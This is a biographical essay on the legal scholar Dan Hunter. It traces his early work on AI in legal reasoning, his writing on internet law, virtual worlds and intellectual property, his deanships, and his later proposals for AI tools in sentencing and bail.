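# Dan Hunter: Career of an Australian Legal Scholar and Law Dean

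## Education and early research on AI in law, to 2001

Dan Hunter is an Australian legal scholar who trained in law and computer science. Hunter leads the law school at King's College London, the Dickson Poon School of Law, as its executive dean. Earlier posts were as founding dean of Swinburne Law School in Melbourne and then as executive dean of law at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. King's College London's profile, *Dan Hunter*, lists internet law, intellectual property, AI and legal innovation as areas of expertise. Hunter worked on AI first, starting in the early 1990s, when a program that gave legal advice was usually a list of rules entered by hand.

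### Education

Hunter earned a computer science degree from Monash University in Melbourne in 1987 and a law degree with honours there in 1989. According to QUT, Hunter practised as a barrister and solicitor before entering academia. Hunter then completed a research master's in law at the University of Melbourne in 1996 and a doctorate at Cambridge in 1999. A biographical note in Hunter's *Near Knowledge* (2000) gives the dates of all four degrees.

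By May 1996 Hunter was at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, on a fellowship endowed by Herchel Smith. The doctoral thesis, *Processes in precedent: a multiple-constraint model of legal reasoning* (1999), uses cognitive science, the study of how people think, to examine what it means to decide a case according to precedent. Hunter had been publishing on legal expert systems since 1992, before either research degree, with John Zeleznikow, a computer scientist at La Trobe University in Melbourne. Pairs of one lawyer and one computer scientist did much of the field's work at the time. Hunter was the lawyer in this pair but also had a computing degree.

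### Three ways to put a legal question to a computer

"AI and law" can mean the law that governs AI, such as the rules on who pays when a driverless car hits someone, or an older research field that uses computers to model or carry out legal reasoning. Hunter's work in the 1990s belongs to the research field, and the phrase refers only to that field from here on.

The field's main techniques are easiest to tell apart on a single question: will a court grant this defendant bail?

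Building an expert system for bail decisions takes a specialist in bail law and a programmer. The specialist explains what courts do, and the programmer writes it as a rule: IF the crime was violent AND the defendant has prior convictions THEN refuse bail. The user enters the facts, the program applies the rule, and anyone can read the rule to see the reason for the result. The drawback is that getting rules from the specialist is slow.

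Case-based reasoning works from past cases instead of a general rule. The program stores past bail decisions with their facts, retrieves those most like the new defendant's case, and lists the similarities and differences. In *Case-based reasoning and law*, Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) describe the field of AI and law as one of the main lines of research from which the technique grew.

A neural network turns facts into numbers instead of applying written rules or retrieving cases. Hunter's *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks* (1996) gives the example of a single artificial neuron for bail decisions. It has two inputs, violence with a weight of 0.75 and prior convictions with a weight of 0.65. Each input is 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is absent, and the neuron "fires", meaning no bail, when the weighted sum exceeds 1. A violent defendant with a record scores 0.75 + 0.65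 = 1.4 and is refused bail, while one with a record but no violence scores 0.65 and is granted it.

With those weights, the neuron refuses bail only when both facts are present, as the expert system's rule does. But the weights come from training instead of being written by a person. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's output with the result of each decided case, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, typically over thousands of passes through all the cases. Real networks have layers of such neurons, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by looking at the weights.

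### IKBALS and the Credit Act

Hunter's first large project was IKBALS, a set of tools to help lawyers prepare litigation. George Vossos, Zeleznikow and others had presented a version called IKBALS II in 1991, before Hunter's name appeared on the project. The fullest account is *The IKBALS project* (Zeleznikow, Vossos and Hunter, 1993).

IKBALS was a response to dissatisfaction with expert systems that used only rules. A statute can be converted into rules except where its wording is vague, and in those places lawyers look to decided cases. The system therefore combined a rule-based part with a searchable store of cases.

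The search was unusual because it used rules that an induction algorithm had derived from decided cases, linking facts to outcomes, as indexes to those cases. For example, the cases on injured workers might yield a rule that a worker hurt on the direct route to work receives compensation. When a new client's facts match that rule, the system points the lawyer to the cases behind it, and the lawyer reads them. This is a cautious way to use machine-made rules, which may well be wrong. A wrong rule does damage if it is used to give advice, but in an index it brings up an unhelpful case that a lawyer can put aside.

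To make their parts work together, two comparable systems, CABARET and PROLEXS, relied on a central "blackboard", a shared store where each component posted its partial results for the others to use. Zeleznikow and colleagues instead divided the work among cooperating agents, separate programs that each handled part of the reasoning and interacted with one another. They wanted a kit that developers could adapt to many areas of law, and the looser arrangement is appealing for that purpose.

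The project began with Victoria's statute on compensation for employees injured at work and moved midway to the state's Credit Act 1984, which regulated loans by financial institutions. The team developed the rule-based part of the Credit Act system commercially with a law firm. A companion 1993 conference paper by Vossos, Zeleznikow, Hunter and A. Moore describes the conversion of this product, named the Credit Act Advisory System, from a prototype into a commercial C++ program. The team drew a general method for building rule-based legal systems from this work, and also worked on joining the finished product to the case-based part. The project's research contribution was the agents and the induced indexes, but the law firm's product was a rule-based expert system of the kind that the project had set out to improve on.

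*Building intelligent legal information systems: Representation and reasoning in law* (Zeleznikow and Hunter, 1994), a book in Kluwer's Computer Law Series, has a broader scope. It has chapters on rule-based and case-based systems and discusses the expense of extracting knowledge from experts. It also works through an example of rule induction, based on Australian divorce cases, that Hunter continued to use for years.

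### Neural networks: the right tool on the wrong data

In the 1996 paper, Hunter told practising lawyers that the time was right for neural networks because easy-to-use commercial software was now available. The remaining obstacle, he said, was that lawyers did not understand the technique or trust that it would be worth the effort.

The argument depends on judges' decisions following patterns, which a statistical device can detect. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century doubted that official doctrine predicted what courts would do. Political scientists in the 1960s and 1970s found correlations between appeal judges' political attitudes and the results in their courts, and researchers who studied the lower courts also found regular patterns, often at odds with official doctrine. The device cannot show how judges *should* decide, but a firm does not need to know that to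 estimate a client's chances.

Hunter bluntly acknowledged that neural networks "can't explain worth a damn", so they are no use to an advocate who needs arguments and authorities. They are suited to quick first estimates in car accident claims, divorce settlements, bail hearings and sentencing. A lawyer can also test "what if" scenarios by changing one fact at a time; if the output flips, that fact is probably the one to research.

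Most of the paper's practical advice concerns training data. A network needs hundreds of real cases, and preferably thousands. If a developer invents a thousand cases that follow the rule that drunk drivers lose their licences, a network trained on them will be a costly imitation of the rule that cannot display it. Famous appeal decisions are also a poor choice because they are famous for being exceptional. Developers should instead collect routine cases from the lowest courts.

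In 1999, Hunter published a much harsher assessment in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, arguing that researchers had built legal neural networks badly, with little grasp of legal theory and on unsuitable data. The article refined the position of the 1996 paper, which had encouraged law firms to buy neural networks. A note in that earlier paper already called the choice of training data perhaps the greatest failing of those who had built such systems, and referred readers to a 1994 conference paper for the details. The 1999 article still held that nothing about neural networks made them inherently unsuitable for law, but Hunter was now writing to correct researchers rather than to encourage law firms. The advice to buy looks weak in hindsight, because Hunter conceded in 1996 that the published experiments gave the impression that neural networks were no use in law. The advice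 therefore rested on theory and on success in other fields.

The experiments Hunter criticised included one from 1993 by Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool. Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit, with six conditions, for elderly people who visit a spouse in hospital. For example, the couple had to be married, their capital had to be below a limit, and the claimant had to be of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man. He used a computer program to generate cases, then trained neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) on 2,400 of them and tested the networks on another 2,000.

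The networks got about 99 per cent of cases right, but Bench-Capon found that those with one and two hidden layers made almost no use of age and sex. If the other conditions were met, they would award this pensioners' benefit to a claimant of almost any age, including infants. The network with three hidden layers linked age to sex, but it put the gap between men and women at 15 years instead of the rule's 5, and awarded the benefit to everyone over 40. Four of the six conditions were enough to account for about 99 per cent of the cases, so learning the other two could barely improve the networks' accuracy. A more careful spread of cases brought the networks closer to the real age rule, but they still did not learn the right ages.

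In a 1999 article, Hunter praised the experiment's method but denied that it had much to do with law. The training and test cases both came from rules, so at best the network could recover a doctrine that its designer had already written down. Bart Verheij, an AI and law researcher who reviewed the dispute years later, thought that Hunter had missed the importance of showing that a network can reproduce decisions almost perfectly without finding the rules that produced them. But Verheij agreed with Hunter that the experiment left out much that is typical of law, such as landmark precedents, new circumstances and the values that guide a decision. Bench-Capon devoted much of the following years to those topics.

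Verheij has the stronger argument. Bench-Capon could see that the networks had missed two conditions only because the cases were artificial and the true rules were known. The same failure would go unnoticed in a set of real bail decisions. Hunter's remedy does not solve this problem, because thousands of real lower-court cases can overlap just as the invented ones did. His advice is sound for a firm that wants predictions about cases like those already decided, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants to learn from a network what the law is.

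### Induction

Inductive learning, the technique behind the IKBALS indexes, offered a possible way around that difficulty because it produces rules that a lawyer can read. Hunter wrote about it in a 1998 article, "No Wilderness of Single Instances", and again in *Near Knowledge*, which appeared while he was an assistant professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania.

Before making any claim about machines, both articles argue that lawyers rely on induction as well as on applying rules to facts. In case law, somebody must first get the rules out of the precedents by reasoning from many particular decisions to a general principle. Lawyers like to present their reasoning as the application of rules, and Hunter calls induction one of the most overlooked forms of legal reasoning. The best example is *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a canon of interpretation. Where a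 statute lists a few specific things and adds "or other", a court works out what class the specific things share and reads "other" as limited to that class. If it can find no common class, it will not apply the canon.

*Near Knowledge* uses seven anonymised Australian divorces to show a machine doing the same. The question is whether the court split the property roughly equally, which Hunter defines as awarding the wife between 45 and 60 per cent.

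| Case | Assets of $100,000 or more | Children | Wife working | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 51 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 52 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 53 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 54 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 55 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 56 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An algorithm called ID3, the work of the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan, looks for the attribute that sorts the outcomes most cleanly. It measures the disorder that remains after a split:

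average disorder = Σ_b (n_b / n_t) × [ −Σ_c (n_bc / n_b) log₂ (n_bc / n_b) ]

Here n_t is the total number of cases, n_b the number in branch b, and n_bc the number in branch b with outcome c. A branch whose cases all end the same way has a disorder of 0, and an even mixture of two outcomes has a disorder of 1. Splitting on the wife's employment leaves 0.46, because all three cases with a wife out of work ended unequally and only four cases remain mixed. Splitting on children leaves 0.52, and on assets 0.86. So employment goes at the top of the tree, and the procedure repeats inside the mixed branch. Four rules result:

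1. If the wife does not work, the split is unequal.
2. If she works and the couple is asset-rich, it is equal.
3. If she works, the couple is not asset-rich and there are children, it is unequal.
4. If she works, the couple is not asset-rich and there are no children, it is equal.

A reader can argue with these rules. Hunter asks whether it is fair that children make no difference under the second rule. The rules can also go straight into an expert system, which avoids slow interviews with a specialist.

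This result depends on tidying the data first, and Hunter acknowledges that each cut-off is a human choice that can distort the rules. Without tidying, however, ID3 can produce too many rules. In a related project on Australian family law, it drew 62 rules from 105 cases where a human expert had offered 13. The 1994 book had dropped the names of judges and parties from the table as irrelevant, but by 2000 Hunter preferred to leave them in so that the algorithm could expose a biased judge. This suggestion is doubtful for the parties' names, because every divorce in the table has a different name. By the formula above, those names leave a disorder of 0, so plain ID3 would split on them at once and return seven useless rules, one for each couple. A label unique to each case has to be removed, though a judge's name can be useful when each judge has decided many cases.

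The larger worry is which cases to use, a problem more acute here than with neural networks. Hunter divided cases into landmark cases, which remake an area of law (*Brown v. Board of Education* is the example), leading cases, which restate or adjust it, and commonplace cases, which only apply it. ID3 gives every case the same weight, so it treats a landmark case as one oddity among hundreds, even though that case has made the old cases worthless and introduced considerations that the table has no column for. Hunter therefore criticised Alan Tyree, who had pioneered the method in law, for using the eight English cases on who keeps lost property, all significant decisions of higher courts. The Danish researcher Jørgen Karpf had used large numbers of routine administrative decisions, which Hunter thought much sounder, though Karpf had published too little technical detail for anyone to judge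 the systems themselves.

Although enthusiastic elsewhere in the article, Hunter concludes that induction cannot be trusted as a general model of legal reasoning, because almost any area of law may produce a landmark case. It suits the settled, repetitive work of the lower courts.

### Analogy and precedent

Hunter's thesis dealt with situations in which a lawyer has one or two important precedents and must decide whether they govern a new dispute. "Reason Is Too Large: Analogy and Precedent in Law", which he published in the *Emory Law Journal* in 2001, also addressed this problem.

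The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, which a court follows because the earlier case is the same as the present one, from analogy, which it follows because the cases are similar. Lawyers often blend the two. Hunter explained precedent through the psychology of analogy, using a model by the cognitive scientists Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard in which three pressures shape any analogy at once. These are surface similarity, how well the relations between the things compared match, and the purpose of the person drawing the analogy. None is absolute, and people settle on the comparison that best satisfies them overall.

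An employee who finds a necklace in the employer's building can be compared with the finders in two of Tyree's eight cases. In one, a visitor found banknotes on a shop floor and kept them. In the other, a workman found two rings in the mud of his employer's pool, and the employer won. The indoor find makes the shop case look closer, while the relation of worker to employer favours the pool case. Each side's lawyer also has a purpose that favours one case or the other. On a model of this kind, following precedent means weighing these considerations against one another rather than applying a rule extracted beforehand.

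The legal scholar Scott Brewer had described AI models of legal analogy as rule-based. Hunter objected that the researchers involved worked from cases and never represented their areas of law as rules. Adam Rigoni later replied, in *AARM Wrestling: Comparing Analogical Approaches and Rule Models for Legal Reasoning*, that Brewer was right in one sense, since any computer model of analogy runs on rules, including Holyoak and Thagard's. That is true, but it does little to weaken Hunter's claim, which requires only that the models contain no rules of law, such as rules about bail or lost property. Rules for comparing cases are not rules of law.

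The other, more fundamental criticism concerns binding precedent. Frederick Schauer (2008), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, points out that people ordinarily choose among possible analogies to find one that helps them reach the best decision now. A binding precedent requires a judge to follow an earlier decision even when the judge thinks it wrong. Hunter could answer that the thesis offered a descriptive model of how judges think, and that judges must still recognise which earlier case is relevant. But feeling bound is also part of how judges think, and a model in which every pressure can give way to the others does not easily account for it.

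## Internet law and intellectual property in the United States and Australia, about 2000 to 2014

After moving from Cambridge to the United States, Hunter wrote mostly about the internet and about intellectual property, the law of patents, copyright and trademarks. Hunter remained interested in how lawyers draw comparisons, and the first major article of this period is about the comparison between the internet and land.

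### Four universities

Between about 2000 and 2014, Hunter held posts at the Wharton School, Melbourne Law School, New York Law School and QUT, probably in that order. University biographies list the posts without dates, and other evidence dates only some of them.

| Post | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wharton School | Teaching award in 2000; still there in February 2005 | Start, tenure and departure |
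| Melbourne Law School | A chair in law | All dates |
| New York Law School | Professor there in November 2012 | Start and departure |
| QUT | Before the Swinburne post, which began in November 2014 | Start |

The best guide to the order of Hunter's appointments is an undated biography from his New York years, reproduced in World of Books' *Books by Daniel Hunter*. By then he had taught at Cambridge, had tenure at Wharton and held the Melbourne chair, and still taught at Wharton as an adjunct. His title in early 2005 was still "term assistant professor", so tenure probably came later, and Melbourne after that. Swinburne University of Technology's *Professor Dan Hunter* lists a 2008 Australian Research Council grant, which fits a Melbourne post at about that time but does not prove it.

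Hunter directed the Institute for Information Law & Policy at New York Law School, according to Libertarianism.org's *Dan Hunter Biography*. At QUT he headed the Intellectual Property and Innovation Program and was general editor of the *QUT Law Review*. If he moved to QUT directly from New York, his first stay there lasted less than two years, because Swinburne University of Technology's *Professor Dan Hunter appointed Dean of Swinburne Law School* says he started his next job in November 2014.

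### The internet as land

In the 1990s some lawyers argued that cyberspace was a place of its own, so territorial governments should not regulate it. In his 2003 *California Law Review* article *Cyberspace as Place, and the Tragedy of the Digital Anticommons*, Hunter objected that this argument confused the question of whether people think of the internet as a place with the question of how the law ought to treat it.

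Hunter answered the first question from cognitive science, which had found that people rely heavily on physical metaphors to understand abstract things. They "visit" a website and "enter" a chat room, as if the internet were a place. Hunter traced this metaphor through tort, criminal and constitutional law, and concluded that it was shaping the rules for the internet without lawyers noticing.

The idea of a place causes trouble because land usually has an owner, who can keep people out. A judge who pictures a website as a plot of land will easily see an unwelcome user as a trespasser, even though nobody has physically entered anything.

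A federal court in California decided *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* in 2000. Bidder's Edge let shoppers compare online auctions, and its software collected listings from eBay's public pages. Copyright did not cover the data eBay wanted to control. eBay tried several intellectual property claims but won by arguing that the automated requests trespassed on its servers.

eBay's claim was for trespass to chattels, meaning movable goods, and the owner of goods normally has to show some harm to them. The court found that harm to the servers was likely, but it also remarked that any use of the servers deprived eBay of its property. Later courts relied on the remark rather than the finding. Without the need to show harm, the rule is in effect the one for land, where entering without permission is a wrong even if it causes no damage. This account of the case comes from Mark Lemley, then a law professor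 at Berkeley, whose *Place and Cyberspace* (2003) is the main scholarly reply to Hunter.

If every site owner had such a right, the result could be an anticommons, in which so many people can each block the use of something that nobody can use it. This is the opposite of the "tragedy of the commons", in which nobody can be excluded from a shared field and it is overgrazed. If a service needed permission from 500 site owners, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. Even if all 500 were willing, somebody would still have to find and negotiate with each of them.

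Few services need every owner's consent, and a comparison site can still be useful with some sites missing. Hunter nonetheless expected that competitors would need a licence to reach one another's sites and that poor use of internet resources would become the norm. This forecast was too strong for the web as a whole, since search engines went on indexing it without a separate deal for each site, but it fairly described what had happened to Bidder's Edge.

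Lemley accepted most of this, and called the article "both extraordinarily important and profoundly depressing". He disagreed with Hunter about whether judges could escape the metaphor, which Hunter thought too well established to replace or give up. Lemley pointed out that nobody travels to a web page. A user's computer sends a request to a server that the owner has set up to answer the public, and the server sends back a copy. That is more like getting a catalogue in the post than walking into a shop, and sending one person a copy does not stop others from getting one.

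Judges had also handled imperfect comparisons sensibly in other internet cases. A few early rulings implied that anyone with a website could be sued anywhere, but most courts soon required a closer connection to the place of the lawsuit. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered whether online speech deserved the strong protection that bookshops enjoy or the weaker protection of broadcasters. It found that the reasons for broadcasting's special rules did not apply to the internet, and gave online speech full protection. Lemley added that even if cyberspace is a place, it need not be wholly private. Physical land includes roads and parks, and private owners could not make much use of their own plots without them.

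Lemley has the stronger argument here, and Hunter's own earlier work helps show why. In the model of analogy that Hunter defended in 2001, the purpose of the person making a comparison helps shape it. A lawyer who wants a different result therefore has a reason to press a different comparison, and a judge may accept it.

The California Supreme Court soon gave some support to Lemley's optimism in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Reversing a lower court, it held that a former employee's emails to Intel's staff were not a trespass to Intel's computers. In *Cyberproperty in the United States*, Greg Lastowka, a law professor at Rutgers, later called the decision a landmark but thought the wider question of property rights in online systems was still largely open.

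### Swords, houses and avatars

Lastowka and Hunter also wrote "The Laws of the Virtual Worlds", which circulated in draft in May 2003 and appeared in the *California Law Review* in January 2004. A virtual world is an online setting, such as the game *Ultima Online*, that thousands of people share and that continues when any one of them logs off. Each person acts through an avatar, an on-screen figure that they control. Lastowka and Hunter asked whether the things avatars own are legally property, and whether avatars have rights.

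The argument about property starts from the sale of virtual goods for real money. In 2003 the journalist Julian Dibbell made thousands of US dollars in profit over a few months by selling currency and goods from the game *Ultima Online*. Given such markets, the paper argues, a virtual object is no different in kind from the interests that the law already treats as property. The abstract in Boing Boing's *Code is law in gamespace, too?* (2003) adds that the usual justifications for property also apply, in some cases more strongly than offline. One common justification is that people deserve what they have worked for, and players spend long hours equipping their avatars.

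The article's conclusion is more cautious than its argument. Lastowka and Hunter (2004) looked back on the article in *Virtual Crimes* and wrote only that they had found no obvious reason against recognising legal interests in virtual goods. This leaves open who holds the interest in a magic sword, the player who won it or the company that runs the game.

Hunter defended new property online a year after warning against it, and the two positions are compatible up to a point. A trespass right over a public website stops people from using information that they could all use at once, while a game's software lets only one avatar hold a given sword. Still, if thousands of players had firm legal rights in their swords, the game's designers would also face an anticommons, because each player might object to making swords weaker.

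The article's claim about avatars concerns the rights of people who act through software. The authors described an avatar as a lasting extension of its user, who identifies with it so closely that the pair can be thought of as a "cyborg". The argument does not apply to characters controlled by the game's program, such as shopkeepers and monsters, because they have no user, and the article makes no case for the rights of AI systems. The idea of avatar rights predated the article. In *Law and Virtual Worlds*, Lastowka credited it to the game designer Raph Koster.

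The article favoured leaving the governance of virtual worlds to their communities and the market. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, thought legal regulation was inevitable because virtual worlds were becoming an important part of people's lives. The article's own view of property supports Balkin's position, because a court that decides who owns a virtual house has already begun to regulate the virtual world.

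*Virtual Crimes* examines whether stealing such a house is a crime. A man in Japan had broken into another player's account and sold her virtual house for real money. Lastowka and Hunter concluded that taking or destroying virtual goods would not usually be criminal, but that exploiting a game's software for money might violate computer trespass statutes. This distinction seems sensible, since some games allow players to rob each other.

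Hunter and Lastowka kept working together. In *Virtual Justice*, Lastowka (2010) reworked material from both papers and from a third he wrote with Hunter, "Amateur-to-Amateur" (2004). In September 2013, ten years after the first draft, the two joined the legal scholar Melissa de Zwart in editing an issue of the *Journal of Virtual Worlds Research* on law (announced in de Zwart, 2013).

### Games at work

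Hunter also wrote a book for managers with Kevin Werbach, who taught legal studies and business ethics at Wharton. *For the Win*, published by Wharton Digital Press in November 2012, explained gamification, the use of game design in activities that are not games. It grew out of a Wharton course on the subject that the two had put together. Werbach thought that Hunter's work on virtual worlds and background in cognitive psychology suited the topic.

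Gamification takes what keeps people playing games and builds it into work or shopping. The interview *Werbach and Hunter on For the Win* (2012) gives the example of Microsoft, which needed staff to look for translation errors in half a million Windows 7 dialogue boxes and made the job a competition between offices. Hunter said that people took part because they enjoyed solving puzzles, finding more errors than others and playing for a national team. Pay was not the motive, and Hunter warned that cash rewards can backfire and that competition puts some people off.

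Critics called gamification hype, with some reason, because many early schemes did little more than hand out points and badges. Wharton Executive Education's *For the Win* (2012) also criticised those schemes, complaining that companies added game elements "like caramel syrup on a sundae", but it promised that good design could transform business. The Microsoft example is weak evidence for that promise. It shows that employees will take part, but without a similar group doing the same work in the ordinary way, nobody can tell how much the game added or which part of it helped.

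The interviewer also asked what users get when a company uses a game to collect free content and personal data from them. Hunter answered that they get fun and engagement and would usually lose little, and he compared gamification with advertising, casinos and YouTube. Werbach thought that existing law could deal with abuses and that an abusive system was unlikely to work for long. Casinos fit that argument poorly because they have kept customers for a very long time, including customers they harm.

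Law is also a way of getting people to behave as society wants, mostly through penalties and incentives. Werbach and Hunter were exploring whether game design could make obeying it more engaging, an idea that came up at the end of the interview. Werbach did not expect game design to replace ordinary rules.

The book did well enough to have successors. *The Gamification Toolkit* (Werbach and Hunter, 2015) covered the components of game design in more detail, and *For the Win, Revised and Updated Edition* (Werbach and Hunter, 2020) extended the subject to education, government and social impact.

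### Who owns culture

The worry about too much private property online was part of a broader complaint about intellectual property. *Culture War* (Hunter, 2005) described how far intellectual property had expanded in the United States. The copyright term, originally 14 years and renewable once, had grown to almost two human lifespans. Patents had come to cover human gene sequences, and trademarks had come to cover the shape of a Coke bottle.

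For a long time, few people outside business objected to the growth of intellectual property rights. Hunter describes a talk that David Lange, a young law professor at Duke, gave in the late 1970s on whether the heirs of Bela Lugosi and Rudolph Valentino could control the use of the dead actors' images. Lange expected it to interest a few estate lawyers, but a group of screenwriters questioned him anxiously, because a new right for the heirs would take away the screenwriters' freedom to write about famous people. Lange went on to argue that the public domain, the stock of material that anyone may use, was valuable in itself and not just what owners had left over.

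Opponents had accused copyright reformers of Marxism. Hunter replied, half in earnest, that a Marxist revolution was under way but that the reformers were not leading it. He saw it in open source production, where people make software and other works together and let anyone copy and change them. This is a good observation about who controls the means of making culture, but it fits Marxism only loosely, because many open source licences rely on authors' ownership of copyright to make others share their changes.

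*Amateur Media*, which Routledge published in 2012, continued Hunter's interest in people who create outside the established industries. The 2008 Australian grant was for research on the same subject. Also in 2012, Oxford University Press published Hunter's introduction to American intellectual property law in its *Oxford Introductions to U.S. Law* series.

Hunter later edited *A History of Intellectual Property in 50 Objects* with Claudy Op den Kamp of Bournemouth University. Cambridge University Press published it in June 2019, when Hunter was at Swinburne. The contributors, who included historians, sociologists and horticulturalists as well as lawyers, wrote about objects such as the *Mona Lisa*, the light bulb and the Lego brick. In *WIPO Magazine*, the editors called intellectual property "the most important subject that most people know nothing about". Hunter had also been researching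 the cultural history of Barbie dolls, modernist furniture and luxury handbags.

### AI in the publications

The biography from the New York years still listed AI among Hunter's areas of expertise and mentioned papers on its use in law, but none of Hunter's principal articles and books from 2003 to 2014 is about AI. *Near Knowledge* and "Reason Is Too Large" came out in 2000 and 2001 but belong to the research of the 1990s. The keywords for *Cyberspace as Place* are cyberspace regulation, cyberlaw and cognitive science. Hunter may have written a shorter paper on AI in this period, since the biographies name only selected works, but on this evidence AI was at most a sideline.

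## Founding Swinburne Law School and leading law at QUT, from 2014

In November 2014 Hunter became the first dean of Swinburne Law School in Melbourne. Swinburne University of Technology had just formed the school and wanted it to concentrate on innovation, creativity and intellectual property. In Josef's *Interview with Dan Hunter, Dean of Law and Professor of Legal Tech*, Hunter said the university wanted a course built around technology and he had the background for it.

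Josef sells software that lets people without programming skills build legal chatbots, and Swinburne was the first university to teach with it. Hunter wanted students to learn what can go wrong when somebody translates a legal rule into code, a problem he knew from building expert systems in the 1990s. He did not want to turn them into programmers, an idea he dismissed with an expletive. He thought every student should at least encounter the technology in ordinary subjects, for instance by discussing automated welfare decisions in administrative law. Those who wanted more could take electives and practical projects. In a conversation with Josef, Hunter recalled that one class had coded its first chatbot within 45 minutes. This shows only that the software is easy to use, and it is harder to find out whether the students learned to spot errors in translating rules into code.

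Hunter stayed at Swinburne for five years. By the time he left, the university also had a degree in criminal justice and criminology under Mirko Bagaric, a prolific writer on sentencing who also directed the law school's research. According to Campus Morning Mail's *Mirko Bagaric takes over*, Bagaric had come in 2016 from Deakin University, where he served two terms as dean, and he succeeded Hunter. The two were already co-authors.

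On 1 November 2019 Hunter returned to QUT, this time as executive dean of law, succeeding John Humphrey. The faculty was among the largest in the country and included a School of Justice. QUT's vice-chancellor, Margaret Sheil, expected him to prepare it for the future practice of law and to support the School of Justice in its ambitions for social change. Hunter told Josef that he wanted to apply what he had learned about technology to areas such as criminal justice. He also liked the idea of teaching law the way universities teach health, with separate schools for different kinds of work, because people in compliance, immigration and corrections do legal work without being lawyers. He said this idea was driving him, but did not describe it as a plan that QUT had adopted.

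He kept teaching as executive dean, and QUT listed his classes as Legal Technology, AI & Law, and Legal Innovation. He was also a chief investigator in a $71 million Australian research centre on automated decision-making and founded the Future Law Podcast, about how law is changing, according to his profile in The Conversation. He had also been involved in three startups, according to the author's note to his *The Death of the Legal Profession and the Future of Law Schools* (2018).

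By 2018, AI was again at the centre of Hunter's research. In July that year he told a Melbourne audience that he had spent twenty years in the "salt mines of AI", when few people took any interest, and that people now often asked him about it (Swinburne University, *Legal professionals need to adapt or they will be left behind*, 2018). Twenty years overstates it, since he published little on AI between 2003 and 2014. But neural networks, which he had urged law firms to adopt in 1996, had become good enough to justify the attention.

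### Predicting who will reoffend

Hunter did most of this work with Bagaric and Nigel Stobbs, a senior lecturer in law at QUT. The three published an article on AI in sentencing in 2017 and two much longer articles in American law reviews in 2020. *A Framework for the Efficient and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Hunter, Bagaric and Stobbs, 2020) covers criminal justice from policing to parole. *Erasing the Bias Against Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Future Criminality* (Bagaric, Hunter and Stobbs, 2020) defends one use of AI, the prediction of reoffending, against its critics.

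Criminal justice already depends on predictions. A judge deciding bail has to guess whether the defendant will commit a crime or fail to return to court. A parole board guesses whether a prisoner is safe to release, and a sentencing judge may add years for someone who seems likely to offend again. A risk assessment tool makes the same estimate from the records of earlier offenders.

New Jersey's Public Safety Assessment is a simple bail tool that uses nine factors, including the defendant's age, earlier convictions, missed court dates and whether the current charge is violent. Its developers chose the factors using data from about 1.5 million bail decisions in 300 American jurisdictions. A second procedure then combines the score with the charge. Anyone charged with murder, rape or robbery gets a recommendation against release, whatever the score. This second step adds to the statistics an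 IF-THEN rule of the kind Hunter had written about in the 1990s.

Hunter and his colleagues proposed going further by putting the factors from existing parole tools into a neural network and training it on records of who reoffended. In sentencing, a program would take a fixed list of aggravating and mitigating factors, learn how much weight to give each, and suggest a penalty. Police would use forecasts of where crime is likely and software that monitors street cameras. They admitted that the few studies of predictive policing were not definitive. The cameras troubled them less, because an officer would look at the footage only when the software raised an alarm. That would limit what officers see, but the software would still analyse footage of everyone.

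The two articles differ on how much authority the computer should have. In *A Framework*, the suggested sentence is a reference point, and the judge may depart from it when a case is unusual. Bagaric and colleagues recommended starting that way, without asking judges for reasons when they disagree. Later, under their proposal, judges would have to adopt the computer's decision unless they gave reasons for rejecting it.

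One practical argument for that second stage is that an optional tool may change very little. Virginia has had a risk tool for sentencing since 1994, yet judges there still sent to prison 59 per cent of the defendants it rated low-risk. One judge told researchers that he or she paid the worksheets little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." A presumption in the tool's favour changes more, but it also makes the tool's mistakes harder to correct, because a busy judge can avoid writing anything by agreeing with the tool.

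### The case against judges

The authors' main argument is comparative. Critics measure algorithms against perfection, they say, when the real alternative is a judge, and judges do badly.

Some of their best evidence concerns consistency. In one group of federal judges in Boston, the three most lenient gave sentences averaging 25.5 months or less, while two others averaged more than double that. In Dallas, judges' median sentences ranged from 60 to 121.5 months. Other studies found bias. In one, 77 per cent of unattractive defendants went to prison, against 46 per cent of attractive ones. Black offenders receive longer sentences than white offenders for similar crimes. *A Framework* puts the difference at 22 per cent and *Erasing the Bias* puts it at 12 per cent, although both cite the same two papers. A program has no moods or unconscious preferences, and it always gives the same answer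 to the same facts.

The evidence about accuracy is weaker. Bagaric and colleagues wrote that judges predict reoffending barely better than a coin toss, while the best tools are right about 70 per cent of the time. For the claim about judges, they cite an earlier article that Bagaric co-wrote. The 70 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of people reoffend. If 30 in every 100 do, someone who predicts that nobody will reoffend is also right 70 per cent of the time.

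An experiment described in the same work makes the comparison look closer still. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on 137 pieces of information about a defendant. They recruited about 400 people online with no legal training, gave them seven facts about each of a sample of real defendants, and asked who would reoffend. The volunteers were right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. This suggests that a short list of relevant facts can do as much for accuracy as an elaborate program. It doesn't vindicate judges, who see much more than seven facts and may be distracted by the extra information.

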